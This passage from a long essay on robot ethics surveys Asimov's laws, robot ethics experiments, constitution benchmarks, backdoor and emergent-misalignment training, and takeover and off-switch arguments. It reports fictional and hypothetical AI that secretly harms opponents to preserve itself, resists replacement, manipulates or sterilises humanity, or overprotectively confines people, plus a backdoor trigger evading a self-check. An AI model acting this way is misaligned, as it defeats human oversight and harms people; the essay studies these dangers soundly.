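The robot has to recognise human beings, which can be hard at night beside a road and harder still when somebody is trying to deceive it. Armies use decoys, so a military robot might have only seconds to tell a child from a machine made to look like one. If the law also covered animals or intelligent machines, the robot could no longer rely on biological signs such as body heat or DNA.

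It also has to foresee what its actions will cause. If only immediate effects counted, a killer robot could obey the law by arranging for its victim to die a week later. A longer limit would have the same loophole, and with no limit at all the robot would have to predict the distant future, including the effects of its own later choices. (Whether any program could do this reliably is partly a mathematical question, which comes up again with proofs of safety.)

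Finally, the robot has to decide which consequences are harmful and how much they matter. Génova and colleagues point out that a robot looking after a child must compare pleasure, health and education, and that programmers usually do this by multiplying each by a more or less arbitrary number. Suppose the household robot scores the grandmother's walk at +6 for her enjoyment and −3 for the risk of a fall. The total is +3, so it fetches her shoes. If a programmer makes risks count triple, the total becomes −3 and the robot hides them. The First Law provides no way to tell which weighting is right, and people often don't know what is good for them either.

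The law's "through inaction" clause makes all of this worse. At any moment, somebody in the city is choking or stepping in front of a car while the robot waters plants. Read literally, the law would require the robot to leave the flat permanently to help such people. An engineer could limit the duty to people nearby, but would then have to specify how near, and whether the robot must interrupt a smoker.

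An alternative is to forbid only intended harm. Génova and colleagues note that this is closer to how older moral traditions judged people, and it would spare the robot from having to predict everything. However, someone would have to define what it means for a robot to intend something. The rule would also not protect the family whose robot blocked the fire door with plant pots, because the robot never meant to trap them.

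### The robot at the edge of the hole

A robot can still follow a version of the First Law if its builders settle the definitions in advance for one small situation. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, did this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots often used in research. One, A, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres without entering a square "hole" 60 centimetres wide that existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles, but it was heading straight for the hole and couldn't detect it.

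A's controller included what the researchers called a consequence engine. Every half second, it simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and estimated how dangerous each would be for both robots. Winfield and colleagues illustrated the idea with four moves and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
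| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |

A chose the move that was least dangerous for the human. If all moves were equally safe for her, it chose the one that was safest for itself. In the table, the least dangerous move for her is for A to bump into her. The two halves of the First Law conflict even in this tiny example, since A can prevent the fall only by risking a minor injury to her.

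The rule worked when only one robot was in danger. A headed H off in every run, and H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that H and H2 would approach the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, A saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

A usually had enough time to save at least one robot. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) explained that A would start towards one robot, notice the other, change course and arrive too late for either. A recalculated from scratch each time, and the rule gave it no reason to finish a rescue it had started. A succeeded largely by chance, when small differences in timing made one robot appear to be in danger first.

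This fault looks easy to repair. A reader of the blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, modern robots break a tie at random and then stick to their choice. A programmer could copy that, but would still have to decide whether it is right to choose between two people at random. Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for this, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

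The experiment shows that a robot can act on a rule about harm in real time once people have defined the rule's terms. A didn't have to recognise a human or find the hole, because a tracking system gave it both positions, and harm meant only entering a square or colliding. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), a follow-up, explained that A scored each move by adding up its progress towards its goal, the danger to itself, the danger to the others and its distance from them, each multiplied by a weight. These weights are the same sort of coefficients that troubled Génova and colleagues, but in this experiment the researchers could choose values that worked.

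### Changing one line

A rule that protects people also has to stay in place. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much work it would take to reverse one. They imagined a robot helping its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. In the laboratory, two humanoid robots played the owner and the helper, and two marked spots on the floor represented the cups. The helper knew which spot was correct.

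About once a second, the helper used the owner's direction to work out which spot she was approaching. It then compared five options: doing nothing, going to the left or right spot, or pointing to either one. For each option, it predicted where it and the owner would end up and gave each of the two a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for being farther from the wrong spot. The three experiments differed only in how the program used those two scores.

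| Version | Score the helper maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The owner's | Pointed to the correct spot when she headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own | Went to the correct spot itself and ignored her |
| Aggressive | Minus the owner's | Pointed to the wrong spot when she headed for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield had to change only one line of code to turn one version of their robot into another. A robot has to predict what a person will do and know what she wants in order to help her, and it can use the same abilities to cheat her. Any robot able to follow the First Law would therefore also have much of the ability it needs to break it.

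The helper turned against its owner because people edited it. The experiments are therefore evidence about careless or malicious designers, which is how Vanderelst and Winfield used them. They considered making robots check their ethical rules against a secure server, but thought that determined hackers would get around this, and concluded that only law and regulation could address the problem. A robot with a will of its own might also be able to edit the line itself. If it can change what it wants, it can change a rule stored among its wants.

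### Writing the rules in English

Engineers can give rules in ordinary sentences to robots that run on language models, whose ethics aren't contained in any one line of code. As recently as 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They then do roughly what it ruled out by putting a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's instructions.

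The team at Google DeepMind built a collection of test questions called ASIMOV to measure whether such rules help. They took photographs from robots' cameras, used an image generator to add hazards such as a small child or a chainsaw, and used a language model to propose good and bad next actions. They also drew on hospital reports of real injuries. The collection contains almost three million proposed actions, but only 2,273 are used for testing, and people labelled 1,140 of those. The model had to classify each action by whether it was undesirable or broke the model's constitution, and was scored on how often its answers matched people's.

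The team tested hundreds of constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They wrote some by hand and had a model generate others from the hazards. They also had a model look for situations in which a rule would fail and amend the rule to cover them. In a second version of the test, they told Gemini that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution.

| Rules given to the model | Ordinary test | Good and bad reversed |
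|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. In the ordinary test, Asimov's laws added only 1.5 points to the model's score without rules, and amending them made the results worse. Most of the model's good judgment came from its training. The rules mattered more when that judgment was corrupted. However, the comparison with no rules is a little unfair, because a model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

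Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because they need less interpretation. A model can detect whether a robot has left a fenced area even if it classifies good actions as bad and bad ones as good. But the 128 amended rules total almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so few owners would read them.

The team also had a model watch live video and judge instructions. It correctly rejected using a knife on a hand. It also rejected cutting a banana, because one of its rules was to protect fragile items, and cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The team didn't consider the egg judgment a clear mistake, since some people object to eating eggs. They concluded that a perfect constitution can't exist, because nobody can foresee every situation, and that a robot needs common sense to interpret its rules. They said their constitutions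 were for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

A companion project, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People found the fictional machines' own decisions acceptable 21.2% of the time. The model agreed with people on 79.4% of answers with no rules and on 95.8% with a constitution generated from the stories.

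The second figure is impressive, but it comes from 264 human-labelled answers to 51 questions, and the researchers kept only answers on which people agreed. It therefore leaves out the dilemmas that divide people, where a rule is most needed. The model also got some plots wrong, though this matters little for a test of judgment. More worryingly, one rule generated from the 1920 play *R.U.R.* allowed a robot to start violence against humans in immediate self-defence, which Asimov's Third Law never permits.

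Both benchmarks test whether a model recognises a bad action when somebody describes it, but a robot has to notice the danger itself and know what its own body can do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, made up of 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures paired with physical limits. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the danger, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower in videos than in text.

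The picture tests used rules much clearer than the First Law. In one example, the rule was that the model's robot couldn't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and a user then asked the model to point to objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the responses broke the rule. The models didn't have to define "harm", but they still had to judge from a picture what an object weighed or whether it would slip from a gripper. Letting the models reason for longer and training them on such cases both helped.

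These scores are more than a year old. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and in responding to people nearby. Google also introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's body, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, calls this test necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops a robot when someone comes close is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

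### Training on the rules, and refusing orders

Putting a constitution in a model's instructions doesn't change the model itself. Kolář (2026) put the rules into training instead in *Emergent Alignment*. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating at programming tasks, could start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář repeated that training with a small model but had it check its own answers against Asimov's Three Laws. When it judged an answer unethical, the training pushed it away from that answer and towards a better one.

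A larger model then graded its replies to 24 ordinary questions. They averaged 91 out of 100 with the self-check and 85 without it. The model still learned to cheat at programming, as the experiment intended, but the bad behaviour didn't spread. But the method had a serious gap. When Kolář tried it on a model trained to misbehave only after a hidden trigger, the self-check found nothing wrong until the trigger appeared.

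Kolář also varied the rules. Adding the Zeroth Law made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the laws with the question of what Jesus would do, or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. Each wording probably prompted the model to apply ideas about ethics that it already had. But the 24 questions were harmless, and Jesus, Asimov and a reasonable person would mostly agree on them. The result is therefore little evidence about cases where protecting a person and protecting humanity require different actions.

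Rules against harm also mean that a robot must sometimes disobey. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss when a robot should disobey and when its user may override it. A robot guide dog should not step into the road on command if a driver is running a red light. A nursing robot should set aside a patient's request for water if another patient's heart is stopping. In every case, they argue, the robot must give its reasons, and a user who overrides it must accept liability.

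| Why the robot refuses | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task endangers the user | Yes |
| The task endangers others nearby | No |
| The task would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The robot has something more useful to do | In an emergency |

This scheme gives people more freedom than Asimov's First Law, under which the robot could keep the grandmother indoors for her own safety. Here, she could accept the risk and demand her shoes. But the scheme is still a sketch and is partly inconsistent. The guide dog's owner can apparently override the dog, because the danger is to the owner, yet Slavkovik and colleagues say elsewhere that nobody should be able to override a refusal in that case. They also give the example of a robot that refuses to send fraudulent emails. The user could override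 the robot if its refusal were classified as an ethical objection, but not if it were classified as a response to danger to others.

None of the categories concerns humanity as a whole. That is reasonable for a household robot, which would rarely have to consider humanity's interests, but it leaves open what a robot should do when the interests of the person in front of it conflict with those of the species.

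### Serving the species or serving each person

Asimov imagined one answer in "The Evitable Conflict", published in 1950. In the story, four computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052, and small errors have begun to appear in their work. The errors turn out to be deliberate, and the people who lose their positions because of them are all connected with a movement to get rid of the Machines. The Machines have reasoned that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves by doing a little harm to a few opponents, and they keep this secret because knowing would upset people.

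Nobody dies or goes hungry, and wars have ended. But people can no longer choose to live without the Machines, because anyone who organises for that loses influence without learning why. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist in the story, finds this acceptable because economic forces and the climate always controlled humanity's future. She overlooks that the Machines, unlike a drought, single out the people who are working against them.

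The Zeroth Law also has a logical problem because it always outranks the First Law. Suppose a robot believes there is one chance in a billion that a biologist's work will lead to human extinction. Under a strict ranking, that chance outweighs the biologist's certain death. A weaker law might count only large risks to humanity, but someone would have to choose the threshold, and the robot would still have to estimate the risk. Asimov recognized this difficulty in his 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, in which a robot acts on the Zeroth Law and then breaks down because it can't be certain that it has helped humanity.

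Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" describes the opposite failure. Its robots, the humanoids, exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they apply this to each person without exception. They do all the work and driving. They forbid sports and carpentry because people might get hurt, and they lock away sharp tools. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they treat people who remain unhappy with drugs or brain surgery. By the end, the main character has nothing to do but sit with his hands folded, pretending to be content.

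The humanoids follow their rule perfectly, so the rule itself causes the disaster. It protects safety and comfort but gives no weight to a person's own purposes. The grandmother's hidden shoes are a smaller example of the same problem. An engineer could add freedom to the things the robot must protect, roughly as Gewirth's principle would. The robot would then have to weigh freedom against safety in every case, which would reopen the argument about coefficients.

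Williamson's story also shows that protecting each person doesn't necessarily protect the species. The humanoids keep everyone alive and well fed, but humanity no longer invents, explores or governs anything.

### Could a duty not to harm people threaten humanity?

In fiction, the author decides what the rules lead to. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a powerful machine could follow respectable moral rules against harm and still endanger humanity. He assumes that engineers can give a machine whatever principles they choose. He uses "safe" mainly to mean unlikely to cause extinction or a catastrophe on that scale.

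Deontological theories judge actions mainly by duties and permissions, and not by how good the overall results are. A strict version might forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million. Many philosophers find that unacceptable and prefer a moderate version, in which it takes a much larger benefit to justify a given harm. The moderate version looks like an ideal rule for a robot, but D’Alessandro applies it to having children:

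1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Helping to cause pain is a kind of harm, and helping to cause pleasure is a kind of benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits a new person can expect from life are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

Suppose a life contains five units of good for every unit of bad, and the rule counts harms ten times as heavily as benefits. Most people would call that a good life, but the rule forbids creating it because the bad outweighs the good ten to five. The philosopher David Benatar had already reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, a claim D'Alessandro's version doesn't need.

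So far, the machine has a reason only to avoid helping anyone have children. Most deontologists hold that a duty not to kill concerns one's own killings, and doesn't require killing a murderer to prevent more killings. A machine that thought births were wrong might therefore not interfere with people having children. D'Alessandro describes two ways it might interfere anyway.

A machine might harm people now to prevent itself from committing a larger wrong later, which some philosophers hold is permissible if the present wrong is smaller. Suppose it expects people to use it, or later versions of it, to settle other planets and so help create enormous numbers of new people. Estimates of the possible future population run to 10²³ and beyond, compared with about 10¹⁰ people alive today. Given those numbers, the machine could regard disabling everyone alive as the smaller wrong. Even if it might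 commit no wrong along the way, it could still decide that painlessly sterilising people was permissible.

The other way is persuasion. A machine that takes its duties seriously would presumably prefer people to follow them too. It could try to convince humanity to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a small group of leaders. Almost any moral theory allows honest argument, and D’Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between extremely skilful argument and manipulation.

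D'Alessandro argues that if such a machine just refused to help or switched itself off, its owners would replace it with one that obeyed. Whether the machine would try to prevent this depends on whether it saw its replacement as a future self, something like its child, or a stranger whose actions were not its responsibility. He doesn't say which view it would take, and the first of his two routes is much weaker if it sees the replacement as a stranger.

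Other people will reject the premise about how heavily harms count. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the life in the example would pass easily, with five units of good against two. D'Alessandro objects that the closer the theory comes to weighing harms and benefits equally, the more it resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results and can recommend sacrificing a few people for many. Equal weights would allow such sacrifices, but counting harm double still seems a real restriction. This is probably the best reply to the argument, though somebody would have to choose the weight, and a machine that applied it to billions of lives would magnify any mistake.

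An absolute ban on killing people, added without changing the robot's moral theory, would stop the robot from moving if applied literally, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of killing someone. If the ban applied only above a certain probability of death, the robot would need further guidance when every option exceeded that threshold. It should prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction, but a rule that only forbids both doesn't rank them.

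A person whose moral theory recommended ending humanity would usually have the common sense to conclude that the theory was wrong. D'Alessandro says we can't rely on a machine to do the same. Today's language models seem more likely to do so than the machine he imagines, because they interpret their rules using everything else they have learned. However, Sermanet and colleagues found that rules which leave much to interpretation fail when the model's judgment is bad. Strict rules offer some protection against a corrupted model, but they may lead a well-meaning one to absurd conclusions that looser rules could let it avoid.

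The argument requires a very capable machine that holds rigidly to one moral theory, so it doesn't predict how household robots will behave. But it refutes the idea that a machine sincerely committed to avoiding harm must be safe for the species. When moral rules and safety conflict, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because extinction can't be undone and partly because the moral theory might be mistaken.

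### Losing influence without any single harm

In each danger so far, a machine does something to people, such as overriding, sterilising or persuading them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any such act, and without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even when nobody in charge cares about them. As machines take over more of the work, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. Competition makes it hard for any one institution to resist this change, because those that keep people in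 charge may be slower and more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe.

Suppose the farmer hires a robot because it is cheaper than a labourer, the town hall uses another to handle complaints, and the family asks a third for advice on how to vote. Every robot obeys its owner and injures nobody. After thirty years, the town might run on decisions that no resident understands or can change, though an inspector who checked each robot against the First Law would find no violation.

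This future is possible but has not been observed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Voters could also notice the change and pass laws against it, as they have with other economic changes that harmed them. The argument is most worrying if the institutions voters would need to pass such laws are among the first to stop depending on them.

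A rule for individual robots is badly suited to this danger, because the harm depends on how many jobs robots do in total and who can still overrule them. Asimov's Second Law would make matters worse, because it requires each robot to accept the work its owner gives it. Under the Zeroth Law, a robot could refuse to work for the farmer so that the town still needed labourers, but it would be deciding for the town how people should live.

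## Can a robot learn what is good for us when we are unsure of it ourselves?

Anyone who writes rules for a robot has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and how to weigh the grandmother's enjoyment of a walk against the risk of a fall. The robot might instead learn this by watching her. If she goes out in the rain for bread that a shop would have delivered, she evidently values something about the trip, and the robot can learn that without anyone defining it. Such learning would also answer Wiener's warning that a machine may pursue the purpose we stated and not the one we meant, because nobody would have to state a purpose.

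### Working backwards from behaviour

An ordinary planning program starts with a goal, expressed as a score for each outcome, and works out what to do. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described algorithms that do the reverse. The robot observes what a person does and looks for a score that would make those actions sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning and the score a reward function. A robot that knows what the grandmother is trying to achieve could help her in new places and do some things better than she does. Copying her would be simpler, but the copied actions would be no better than hers and might be useless in an unfamiliar kitchen.

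People don't always choose what suits them best, so most versions assume only that they choose better options more often than worse ones. In the usual formula, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × *U*(*c*))

where *U*(*c*) is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they pick what they value. If β is zero, they choose at random. Suppose the grandmother values tea one unit more than coffee. With a β of 1 she picks tea 73% of the time, and with a β of 3 she picks it 95% of the time.

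Even this small example is ambiguous. If the robot sees her pick tea 73% of the time, she might like it one unit more and have a β of 1, or like it two units more and have a β of 0.5, because her choices depend only on the product of β and the strength of her preference. The ambiguity matters little here, since she prefers tea either way. It gets much worse once the robot allows for mistakes that aren't random.

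### The man who keeps eating cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and bad habits. A robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Suppose the grandmother's son eats a slice of cake every evening, and the robot would like to help him.

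| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Well | Buy more cake |
| To avoid cake | Perversely, always taking what he likes least | Throw the cake away |
| Nothing in particular | From habit, whatever he wants | Nothing, since it makes no difference to him |
| Cake, but his health more | Well in the shop, badly at nine in the evening | Help him keep his resolution |

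All four explanations predict the same slice of cake every evening. Most people who knew him would probably choose the last. The other three correspond to explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour. In their version, the man who chooses well wants to do whatever he does, the perverse man wants to do anything else, and the man of habit would do the same things regardless of what he wanted.

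Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what he would do in every possible situation. If he refuses cake at the dentist's, the robot can conclude that he wants cake only at home, or that he hates it only at home. For any set of wants and any behaviour, some planner turns those wants into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the wants completely. The robot therefore can't rule out any set of wants, and it has no safe choice. Whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which its shortfall is at least half that of the worst mistake it could have made.

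The paper's more surprising result is that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when many explanations fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and the three odd ones contain almost nothing else. A program for one of them needs only a description of what he does and a line saying that this is what he wants. The sensible explanation needs more, such as how much he values his health and how far his resolve weakens by the evening. Human biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

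Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also doesn't show whether the person loves or hates something. An explanation in which the person chooses what they want most can be reversed, so that they want the opposite and choose what they want least. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer.

The claim that the sensible explanation of a person must be long is a conjecture. The argument for it is informal, and nobody has written out such an explanation to measure its length. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be short. But the minus signs don't depend on the conjecture, and they alone leave the robot unsure whether to buy the cake or throw it away.

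### What the robot would have to assume

Even so, people read each other's wishes fairly well. The grandmother knows that her son wishes he ate less cake, and her neighbour would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. A robot could use them too, so the result doesn't prove that robots can't learn human values. But somebody has to give robots the assumptions, and the robots can't check them by watching people.

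The simplest assumption, used in the formula for tea, is that people choose well apart from random slips. This works when the slips cancel out. But the son's mistake, if it is one, happens every evening, so the robot would only become more certain that he wants the cake.

Programmers could instead give the robot a list of known biases, such as caring too much about the present. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that the list may leave out something important, and the robot will then draw the wrong conclusions about what people want. Other researchers have tried to let the machine learn people's biases and preferences together. One attempt starts by assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjusts to fit what they do, so it still depends on an assumption about people.

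Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Eating the same thing every evening, for example, saves the effort of deciding. The robot would then give more weight to choices made after long thought, so the son's Sunday shopping list would count for more than what he took from the fridge on Tuesday. They think this might avoid the problem, though Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that anyone could do it in practice. Long thought is also imperfect evidence, since some people use the time to find an excuse.

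Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that he can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting as if he does. She calls, matching his bet instead of giving up. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her move is the same either way. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. To check this in her brain, a neuroscientist would first have to establish which activity represents an expectation of winning.

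Language models offer a more practical route, since they learn from huge amounts of text in which people discuss each other's wishes and weaknesses. A robot that ran on one would probably settle on the broken resolution straight away. This is the best reply to the proof, because the text supplies the shared assumptions without anyone having to list them. But the text also contains people's disagreements about those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

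### Asking people what they want

The robot could ask the son whether he wants the cake. His answer would be useful evidence only if he knows what he wants and says so. Psychologists have tested both conditions.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

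Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and clearly different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26% across all groups. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants gave reasons that can't have influenced their choice, such as a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the woman in the swapped photograph didn't have. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

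Later results vary a lot with the design. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computer-based study with participants in Singapore, people noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. Their preferences also shifted towards the faces they had supposedly chosen, but the shift didn't last for days or weeks. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 40.5% of 264 changes. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitnesses, they noticed 18.9% at once and 60.9% at some point.

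The most serious challenge came in December 2025 with *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that people often notice the swap and don't mention it. In the first of their two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. Eight of the 30 trials involved a swap, and participants looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. They objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained what they had done and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, participants correctly identified 84%. Only 10 people spoke up on the first swap, but 31 later remembered it.

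Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, and on average the participants' pupils widened after both the swaps they mentioned and those they didn't. Many who kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. This is good evidence that the original study exaggerated how little people know about their own choices. It doesn't show that the original participants noticed most of their swaps, because they saw fewer swaps, done with a skilful card trick, and had less reason to be suspicious.

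The newer explanation isn't much better for a robot that relies on asking. Eight of the ten participants who never objected to a swap said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, although they hadn't chosen it. If the robot brings the grandmother the wrong cardigan and asks why she likes it, she may praise the colour out of politeness. The robot would then learn something false about her taste, even though she knew what she wanted.

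### Judgements without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought that people often don't understand even their moral convictions, which are less trivial than their preferences about faces. In the best-known example, he and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once. In the story, they use two forms of birth control and neither is harmed. Most people say at once that it was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding until they remember the birth control, or emotional damage until they remember that there was none. Many can't explain their judgement but still don't give it up.

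Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some participants were flustered by it, while others calmly replied, "I don't know; I can't explain it; it's just wrong." A robot could learn from such people that incest is forbidden, but not what makes it wrong, so it would have little idea how to extend the judgement to cases nobody had mentioned.

Moral dumbfounding is well known, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one study, *Moral dumbfounding* by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), a report from the psychology department at Lund University. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, noted that direct evidence was limited to this study.

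Critics also dispute what it found. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* questions whether the story is as harmless as its writers intended, and reports studies that test a more deflationary explanation. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, likewise argue that people have reasons for these judgements. This seems plausible. A driver who gets home drunk without hitting anyone has still done wrong by taking the risk. Someone may think the same of Julie and Mark but fail to say so when an interviewer keeps repeating that nobody was hurt.

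If the critics are right, people have reasons they can't easily put into words, and a patient robot might draw them out. If Haidt is right, there may be no such reasons. In both cases the robot would be wrong to drop a moral constraint just because the family can't defend it in conversation.

### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

So far the robot has been trying to discover what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal, even if the robot could achieve it. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons, and people often work out their preferences from those reasons when they need to choose. The son may judge a cake by its taste, its effect on his health, and whether refusing it would offend his mother, and he may weigh these differently on her birthday. A robot that recorded only how often he ate cake would miss all of this and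 wouldn't know what to do on an occasion it hadn't seen.

Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom. A person may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good, but a reward function has to give each a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such numbers for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

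They are more worried about systems that work across many parts of a person's life. Developers train language models partly by asking people which of two answers is better, then pushing the model towards the kind they choose. But these people usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, rather than what would be good for the user overall. A robot that tried to get as much approval as possible across all its tasks would also have a reason to steer the family towards easy requests.

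They propose that robots follow the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. In some cases, such standards work better than preferences. A robot that satisfied preferences would give antibiotics to most of the ten million owners who want them for a cold, even if it added up everyone's preferences first. A robot that followed the standards of medicine would refuse, as a good doctor does. Role standards can therefore protect the species in a way that serving each owner doesn't.

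Someone still has to say what a good carer does when the grandmother wants her shoes and her family wants her indoors. People disagree about that as well, though they may agree more easily on rules for carers than on what makes a life go well. Roles also don't cover everything a volitional robot might do. The family made the household robot a cleaner, and nobody negotiated standards for the gardening it took up by itself.

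### When uncertainty makes a robot safer

A robot's uncertainty about what people want may have an advantage. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, tell her its plan and give her the chance to switch it off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of rearranging the grandmother's medicines. It believes that there is an 80% chance this would help her, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance that she would then take the wrong pills, which is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

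0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it asks first and she always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Even without a rule telling it to obey, the robot can work out that it does better by asking, because the person who orders it to stop knows something it doesn't.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth

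0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

| How often she is wrong | Value of asking first | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 |
| One time in ten | 6.8 | 4 |
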